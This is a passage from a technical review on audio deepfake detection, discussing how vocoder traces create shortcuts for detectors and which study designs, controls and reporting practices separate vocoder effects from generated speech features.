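To remove a shortcut, developers have to make sure the classifier can't infer the class from the synthesis system used. *Generating Adversarial Samples For Training Wake-up Word Detection Systems Against Confusing Words* (2022) describes a wake-word detector for which one synthesis system with thousands of voices generated the keywords, ordinary speech and similar-sounding phrases. Any real recordings also need to cover both classes. In the voice-assistant example, adding more real speech only to the harmless class would strengthen the shortcut.

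Another option is to classify a transcript instead of the audio. *AudioGuard* (2026) transcribes speech and applies a text filter to the words, while a separate component detects dangerous sounds and attributes of the speaker, such as a child's voice. The text filter cannot use a vocoder trace, though the component that processes the waveform still could. A transcript also omits the tone of voice, which Ba and colleagues' detector needs.

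Correcting a mismatch between synthetic training speech and real speech means either making the synthetic speech more realistic or helping the model handle both. *SYNT++* (Hu, Armandpour and colleagues, 2021) does the latter by changing batch normalisation, a common step that subtracts a feature's average and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose a feature averages 0 in real speech and 4 in synthetic speech, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. In an even mixture, the average is 2 and the standard deviation 2.24, so a typical real clip becomes −0.89 and a typical synthetic one 0.89. *SYNT++* keeps separate statistics for the two kinds of speech, so typical clips of both kinds become 0. Later layers can then apply what they learn from synthetic clips more directly to real ones. After training, the model uses only the statistics for real speech.

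A large recogniser trained on 960 hours of real audiobooks had a word error rate of 6.9% on hard recordings. Adding an equal amount of synthetic speech in the ordinary way raised the rate to 7.4%. Using separate statistics for real and synthetic speech brought it down to 6.7%, and also rejecting unrealistic synthetic clips lowered it to 6.5%.

Normalising synthetic and real clips with separate statistics would be wrong for the voice-assistant filter. All of its synthetic clips are harmful and all of its real clips are harmless, so this would also remove the average difference between harmful and harmless requests.

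*Task Arithmetic can Mitigate Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Su, Farn and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the model after training. It subtracts the weights of a recogniser tuned on synthetic speech from those of one tuned on real speech, then adds the difference to a recogniser for a new topic that has only synthetic training speech. This reduced the word error rate by 10.03% on average.

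Imitating the recording channel can also help. In *An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation* (2026), adding simulated radio effects to the synthetic training data lowered the word error rate of a speech recogniser for air-traffic radio from 25.7% to 21.9%. A mixture with 30% synthetic data worked best, and raising the share to 50% or 70% brought no further improvement.

Adding real recordings is still the most direct way to correct a mismatch between synthetic and real speech, but the number needed varies widely. *Synth4Kws* (2024) starts with 3.8 million synthetic clips for a keyword spotter that lets users choose their own phrase, and estimates that reaching an equal error rate (EER) of 5% would take about 700,000 real clips.

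## Study designs that separate the vocoder from the label

In an ordinary dataset, only the generated clips have a vocoder trace. To find out whether a detector responds to the vocoder or to the generated features, researchers need clips in which only one of the two changes. Resynthesised speech is the easiest to add, because it combines real features with a vocoder.

### Filling in the grid

Here is a made-up example. A detector recognises the vocoder trace perfectly and uses nothing else. On 1,000 real and 1,000 generated clips, its accuracy is 100%. The researchers then add 1,000 resynthesised clips and label them "real", since the words and the voice haven't changed:

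| | No vocoder | Vocoder |
|---|---|---|
| **Real features** | 1,000 clips, all judged real (right) | 1,000 clips, all judged synthetic (wrong) |
| **Generated features** | Hardly any such speech exists | 1,000 clips, all judged synthetic (right) |

The detector now classifies 2,000 of the 3,000 clips correctly, so its accuracy falls to 66.7%. A detector that labeled every clip "real" would get the same score, so researchers need to report results for each cell separately.

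The fourth cell, generated features without a vocoder, stays almost empty because a spectrogram or a table of tokens has to be converted into a waveform before anyone can hear it. Older methods such as Griffin-Lim can do this without a neural vocoder, but they introduce their own errors. With the other three cells, researchers can measure what a vocoder does to real features and what generated features add once a vocoder is present, but not whether the vocoder hides or exaggerates the flaws of the generated features.

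A classifier could partly avoid this problem by comparing predicted mel spectrograms with those of real recordings, before any vocoder is involved. That would show whether the features differ, but not whether a detector that works on the waveform uses the same differences.

For some confounds, a study can include every combination of factors. *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* mixes speech with background sounds, such as street noise, and covers all four combinations of real or synthetic speech with real or synthetic background. The study leaves out unmixed real recordings because a detector could otherwise have learned to recognise the mixing.

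For the vocoder, researchers have to combine several incomplete designs:

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One vocoder for all systems | Whether acoustic models leave traces of their own | Whether the result holds for another vocoder |
| Every acoustic model with every vocoder | How much each component matters | Real speech still has no vocoder |
| One vocoder or family held out | Whether detection carries over to it | Which cue carried over |
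| Both classes through the same vocoder | The effect of generated features | Whether the trace is the same in both classes |
| One cue removed or added | Whether a trained detector uses that cue | Cues that nobody thought to test |
| Training that penalises vocoder information | Whether a detector can do without it | Whether the penalty really removed it |

### Sharing and crossing vocoders

Giving all synthesis systems the same vocoder is a useful control in studies of source attribution. Pîrlogeanu and colleagues did this and found that a classifier could still identify most systems. The same control doesn't help with detection, because the real clips still haven't passed through a vocoder. It may even strengthen the shortcut, since every fake clip now carries traces of the same vocoder.

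A crossed design pairs every acoustic model with every vocoder. Suppose a detector gives these average scores, where higher means more synthetic (the numbers are invented):

| | HiFi-GAN | BigVGAN |
|---|---|---|
| **Acoustic model A** | 6 | 3 |
| **Acoustic model B** | 5 | 2 |

Changing the vocoder lowers the score by 3, and changing the acoustic model lowers it by 1. If the dataset contained only A with HiFi-GAN and B with BigVGAN, the difference would be 4, and we could not tell how much each component contributed. The vocoder ranking in *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* has this problem because each vocoder was paired with a different text-to-speech system. The full grid would also reveal an interaction between the components. For example, if B with BigVGAN scored 4 instead of 2, the vocoder's effect would depend on the acoustic model.

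*STOPA* (2025) compares ten datasets and finds that only two, its own and one that is not public, systematically vary both acoustic models and vocoders. STOPA contains two pairs of systems that share a Tacotron 2 implementation but use different vocoders. It also trims silences and evens out the volume. But at least three of its eight acoustic models appear in only one system each, so researchers can't use the dataset to check how those models would behave with another vocoder.

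STOPA also scores recognition of the acoustic model and the vocoder separately. When the clips included unfamiliar systems, the best network had an EER of 38.69% for the acoustic model and 37.31% for the vocoder. Both rates are close to chance, so the comparison is weak evidence about which component leaves the stronger trace.

### Holding out a vocoder

Many studies leave a vocoder out of training and test the detector on it. *What Survives the Codec Shift* (2026) does this with the codec DAC and adds two controls. It compares twelve kinds of acoustic features using the same simple linear classifier, so that a more powerful network can't make one kind look better. It also measures how well each kind identifies the system that produced a clip. Features that score high may separate real from synthetic speech by recognising familiar generators, but a high score doesn't prove this, because the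 same features could also contain a cue that all generators share.

A study that leaves only one vocoder out of training can get considerably different results depending on which one it chooses. *Improving Generalization for AI-Synthesized Voice Detection* removed each of LibriSeVoc's six vocoders from the training data in turn, then tested on several datasets. RawNet2's average EER on unseen vocoders was 27.0% without MelGAN in training and 34.6% without DiffWave.

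Researchers also have to check which vocoders are built into the systems they keep. VITS contains HiFi-GAN's generator, so leaving out HiFi-GAN but keeping VITS doesn't hold out that vocoder. Leaving out the whole vocoder family is a stricter test. Even then, passing doesn't show that the detector recognises generated features, because it may be detecting a trace that all the vocoders leave.

### The same vocoder for both classes

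The clearest recent example of a matched design comes from Shin and colleagues, whose results for one detector showed that it recognised F5-TTS speech far better than BigVGAN's trace. They also tested two other detectors and included a control for resampling. BigVGAN works at 24,000 samples a second, and converting a recording to that rate could leave marks of its own. These are the EERs for separating each kind of clip from real recordings that had not passed through a vocoder:

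| Clips | XLSR-SLS | XLSR-Mamba | AASIST, light version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, only resampled | 45.25% | 47.88% | 49.88% |
| LibriSpeech, rebuilt by BigVGAN | 38.00% | 38.63% | 50.63% |
| LibriSpeech text, generated by F5-TTS with BigVGAN | 15.46% | 12.38% | 28.75% |
| VCTK, only resampled | 51.26% | 49.93% | 49.93% |
| VCTK, rebuilt by BigVGAN | 45.94% | 45.27% | 51.33% |
| VCTK text, generated by F5-TTS with BigVGAN | 3.45% | 4.36% | 28.95% |

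Resampling made little difference, so it can't explain the results. All three detectors responded much more to the generated features than to BigVGAN. AASIST has no self-supervised encoder, so the pattern doesn't depend on XLS-R.

A more direct test would use the rebuilt recordings as the real class, so that every clip had passed through BigVGAN. Shin and colleagues don't report that comparison, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If the scores for each kind of clip are normally distributed with the same spread, XLSR-SLS would have an EER of about 24% on LibriSpeech and 4% on VCTK. This would mean that on VCTK it can detect synthetic speech almost entirely without the vocoder trace.

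The generated clips also have their own rhythm and intonation. Two real readings of a sentence also differ in rhythm and intonation, so the comparison doesn't isolate synthesis flaws. Researchers could add a second real reading by the same speaker and rebuild it with the same vocoder. They would also need more acoustic models, since the comparison includes only F5-TTS.

Researchers can also match the classes during training by labeling rebuilt real speech "real", as Cuccovillo and colleagues recommend. Passing finished real and generated clips through the same codec, as in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* and part of ASVspoof 5, is a weaker form of matching because a generated clip has usually passed through two neural decoders, its own vocoder and the codec's, while a real clip has passed through only the codec's. A detector may therefore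 still find traces of the vocoder.

### Removing the tones

A detector may not use every cue available to it. Researchers can test whether it uses a particular cue by removing that cue from the test clips and leaving the detector unchanged. A study of synthetic images provides a good model. Image generators also use upsampling layers, which leave regular peaks in an image's spectrum, and many researchers had assumed that detectors rely on these peaks.

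Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Spectral Peaks*, removed these peaks from 1,000 images from each of eight generators. A pattern that repeats every $P$ pixels can only have peaks at multiples of the frequency $1/P$, so they set the spectrum to zero at and just around those frequencies, except zero. They then converted the spectra back into images and ran published detectors on them, using each detector's usual threshold.

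Five detectors worked well enough on the original images to be worth testing. Removing peaks with a period of 16 pixels reduced the share of images detected by 51% for one detector, 26% for another, and less than 10% for the other three, which evidently didn't need the peaks.

Mandelli and colleagues also built two simple detectors that measure only the energy at the peak positions. These caught about three quarters of the original images. After the removal, their detection rates fell by 83% and 97%, which confirms that the procedure removed most of the peaks. Without this check, the small effect on the other detectors could have meant that the peaks were still there.

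The researchers consider it premature to call the peaks irrelevant. JPEG compression creates a similar pattern every 8 pixels, so detectors trained on compressed images may have learned to ignore it. A detector could also use the peaks when they are present and rely on another cue when they aren't. When the images were real photographs that had passed through a generator's encoder and decoder, some detectors flagged more of them after the peaks were removed, so the removal may leave marks of its own.

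A similar test for speech could use HiFi-GAN, whose tones can appear at multiples of 86.1 Hz when it works at 22,050 samples a second. There are 92 such frequencies below 8,000 Hz. The test would have five steps:

1. Collect real recordings, copies rebuilt by HiFi-GAN, and generated speech that uses the same HiFi-GAN.
2. Cut a notch 2 Hz wide at each of the 92 frequencies. Together, the notches remove only 2.3% of the band.
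3. In a second copy of every clip, cut the same number of notches halfway between those frequencies.
4. Run the detector on all the versions without changing its threshold.
5. Run a simple classifier that uses only the tones, to check that the notches removed them.

If the detector misses more fakes when the notches are on the tones than when they are between them, it uses the tones. The notched real recordings would show whether the filtering itself causes false alarms.

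The simple classifier needs checking before the notches are added. In *Generalising AI-Music Detection*, Bordovský tried to detect generated music from regularly spaced peaks and got an AUROC of 0.37, worse than guessing, because the measure responded to the harmonics of real instruments. Voices also have regularly spaced harmonics. A measure of how steady the peaks were over time reached 0.68, but it missed clips from Suno and Udio.

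Tests in speech have so far used much wider cuts. *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* silences one of six frequency bands at a time. Removing everything below 800 Hz raised an XLS-R detector's EER on fake speech from 21.21% to 32.53%, while removing any other band raised it to at most 24.81%. The 4 to 5.6 kHz band includes the frequency of HiFi-GAN's tone, 5,512.5 Hz. But that band also contains a lot of speech, and the test data mix many systems, so removing it doesn't test the tone itself. Staněk and colleagues reduced the energy between 1,000 and 1,600 Hz to a tenth, and their detectors' error rates stayed between about 4% and 6%.

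Researchers can also add a cue to real speech. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* uses artificial resonances and replaced phase to make training data. The same changes could test an existing detector. If a real clip scores as more synthetic when only its phase has changed, the detector is sensitive to phase.

### Training the detector to ignore the vocoder

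Adversarial training, which Park and colleagues used on a keyword spotter, can also make a detector discard unwanted information. Dao, Matrouf and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multi-Corpus Training in SSL-Based Anti-Spoofing Models*, used a form of it called gradient reversal to hide from a second classifier which dataset a clip came from. They update the encoder's weights $\theta$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_s}{\partial \theta} - \alpha\lambda\,\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

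where $L_s$ is the loss for real or synthetic, $L_d$ the loss for naming the dataset, and $\mu$ the step size. The minus sign before the second term makes the encoder increase $L_d$, while the second classifier keeps trying to reduce it. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 during training.

With three training datasets, the average EER fell from 5.48% without the penalty to 4.69% at $\alpha = 0.1$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, it was 5.43%, although clips no longer visibly grouped by dataset in a plot of the features. The stronger penalty had probably removed useful information too. One of the four test sets, In-the-Wild, had also served as validation data, so the average may be slightly too low.

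Having the second classifier predict the vocoder instead of the dataset creates a problem, because in ordinary data "no vocoder" means "real". If "none" is one of the classifier's possible answers, hiding the answer completely also hides the label, and the detector's EER would be 50%.

Applying the penalty only to synthetic clips avoids this, but it hides only which vocoder made a clip. The detector could still separate the classes using a trace that all vocoders share. To make that trace useless too, the training data must include resynthesised clips labelled "real", so that every vocoder appears in both classes.

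*Improving Generalization for AI-Synthesized Voice Detection* uses a related method, in which a network divides a clip's features into speech content, marks of a particular vocoder, and marks that vocoders share. A decoder must rebuild the clip from these parts, even after the marks of two clips have been swapped. The network uses only the shared marks to classify the clip as real or synthetic. When trained on LibriSeVoc, it had an average EER of 20.27% on unseen vocoders, compared with 30.16% for RawNet2, on which it is based. When trained on ASVspoof 2019, the averages were 38.20% and 39.55%.

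All of LibriSeVoc's synthetic clips are resynthesised real speech, so the shared marks can only come from vocoding. The method makes the detector less dependent on particular vocoders, but it still detects vocoding. Wang and Yamagishi's contrastive loss has the same limit when the synthetic class consists of vocoded speech.

Many clips found online have no vocoder label. *Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection* (2026), which hides the speaker's identity from a detector, gets speaker labels from a separate speaker-recognition model. A vocoder classifier could similarly supply vocoder labels, but it would be unreliable for vocoders absent from its training data. Once the detector is trained, researchers should also train a new classifier to recover the vocoder from the detector's features, because an encoder can learn to make one classifier fail without removing the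 information.

### Matched vocoders without matched traces

*Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) uses 28 public vocoders to turn real recordings into synthetic training data. It assumes this is equivalent to using an ideal text-to-speech or voice-conversion system. But a vocoder may behave differently when its input comes from an actual system, which isn't ideal.

In the earlier notation, where $v^*$ is a perfect vocoder and $\epsilon_v$ the actual vocoder's error, the outputs for predicted features $a(x)$ and for a real recording's features $m$ differ by

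$$v(a(x)) - v(m) = \big[v^*(a(x)) - v^*(m)\big] + \big[\epsilon_v(a(x)) - \epsilon_v(m)\big]$$

The first bracket is the difference that would remain with a perfect vocoder. The second is the change in the vocoder's own error, which is zero only if the vocoder makes the same error on both inputs. For example, an acoustic model that blurs fine detail gives the vocoder spectrograms unlike those it was trained on, and the vocoder may then produce a buzz that it never produces from real features. A matched comparison would include that buzz in the measured effect of the acoustic model.

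To test how much blurring in a spectrogram changes the trace a vocoder leaves, researchers could blur real spectrograms by increasing amounts, pass each version through the vocoder, and measure the trace directly, for example by the level of a fixed tone. A detector's score wouldn't be enough, because the detector might also respond to the blurring itself. Researchers could also repeat the main comparison, between resynthesised and generated speech, with a vocoder trained on both real and predicted features. If the gap shrinks, part of it probably came from the vocoder.

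### Counting vocoders instead of clips

Ten thousand clips from one copy of HiFi-GAN provide good evidence about that copy and little about vocoders in general. Suppose that the true error rate varies between vocoders with variance $\sigma_b^2$, and that results for single clips from the same vocoder vary with variance $\sigma_w^2$. The average over $K$ vocoders with $n$ clips each then has the variance

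$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Kn}$$

More clips per vocoder reduce only the second term.

Liu and Liu's tests on seven held-out speech generators gave an average EER of 2.893%. If each test had used 1,000 synthetic clips, treating all 7,000 as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5% to 3.3%. Treating the seven generators as the sample gives a much wider interval, about 0.5% to 5.3%. The wider interval is still rough because the generators are not a random sample and the seven training sets overlap.

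Using more voices doesn't remove the confound. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) found that one model's clips were surprisingly close to their average in a space of acoustic features, even though the voices varied randomly. The study concludes that the model's signature outweighed the differences between speakers.

An average can also hide a single difficult generator. *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* reports that the XLS-R detector had an EER of 21.21% on fake speech from three sources combined, but 36.70% for a podcast generator absent from training and below 5% for each of the other two sources.

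Repeated recordings create a similar dependence. If five vocoders rebuild the same 1,000 recordings, the 5,000 clips contain only 1,000 different sentences. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* avoids this by using different real test recordings for each codec. Reusing recordings makes vocoders easier to compare, but the uncertainty estimate then has to treat all versions of a recording as a group. Ideally, a study would also include several trained copies of each vocoder, since Zhang and colleagues found that copies with the same architecture leave different traces.

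### Detectors based on prosody or a known speaker

Another approach is to look for flaws in how a sentence is spoken. Cuccovillo and colleagues review detectors that measure prosody (rhythm, stress and intonation), the emotion in a voice, small irregularities in its pitch, or its formants (the resonances of the vocal tract). An expert can explain such evidence in court more easily than the output of a large network.

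One drawback is that speech differs between languages. Nasal vowels are normal in French but might look like an anomaly to a detector trained on another language, and pitch distinguishes words in Mandarin. Another drawback is low accuracy. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026), a detector that used only four measurements of the first formant had an EER that varied by 3.4 percentage points across seven conditions, compared with 13 points for the full set of features. But the paper presents the four measurements as a diagnostic aid because their accuracy isn't competitive, and a detector's EER can be stable simply because the detector is never very accurate.

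These detectors can also pick up the vocoder trace. Software measures pitch irregularities and formants from the finished waveform, and a vocoder can change how regularly that waveform repeats. Rhythm is safer, because resynthesis keeps the timing of the original. But a detector based on rhythm could miss voice conversion, which often keeps the timing of a real speaker. Resynthesised recordings are a good test here too, because a detector that relies only on how someone speaks should still classify them as real.

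A detector can instead check whether a clip sounds like a particular person. It converts the clip and some genuine recordings of that person into lists of numbers that describe the voice, then flags the clip if none of the recordings is similar enough. It needs no synthetic training data, so it can't learn to associate a vocoder with the label "fake".

This method works only for people with suitable earlier recordings. If those recordings are old or come from another kind of microphone, false alarms become more likely, and the right threshold depends on the number and quality of the recordings. Cuccovillo and colleagues also warn that large pretrained models may compare recording conditions instead of voices. A genuine satellite call sent through a neural codec could then fail to match the speaker's earlier recordings. Newer versions compare individual speech sounds or formants, which makes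 it easier to see what caused a mismatch. A convincing voice clone could still pass, since cloning systems try to reproduce the same characteristics.

### What a paper should report

A reader can judge whether the vocoder explains a result only if the paper gives enough detail about the clips:

- **The vocoder:** its exact version and weights, its sampling rate, and whether it learned from real or predicted features. "HiFi-GAN" alone isn't enough.
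- **The combinations:** a table of acoustic models and vocoders, with the number of clips for each pair in training and testing.
- **Results by kind of clip:** separate error rates for untouched real speech, resynthesised real speech and generated speech, and for each vocoder.
- **A fixed threshold:** false alarms and missed fakes at a threshold chosen on other data, as well as the EER.
- **Controls:** results for real clips that were only resampled, and checks for differences in silence, loudness, duration and file compression.
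- **Uncertainty:** separate estimates of how results vary between vocoders, trained copies, speakers and random seeds. The ranges that Shin and colleagues give for generated speech, for example, cover only random seeds.
- **Vocoder information:** how accurately a simple classifier can name the vocoder from the detector's features.

The paper should also state how it labels resynthesised speech, since researchers disagree about this. Reporting the share of resynthesised clips that the detector flags, without calling it an error rate, lets readers apply either label.

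The most useful addition to an existing study often takes little computing time. At the speed Gu and colleagues measured, HiFi-GAN could rebuild a thousand four-second clips (about 67 minutes of audio) in less than half an hour without a graphics card.
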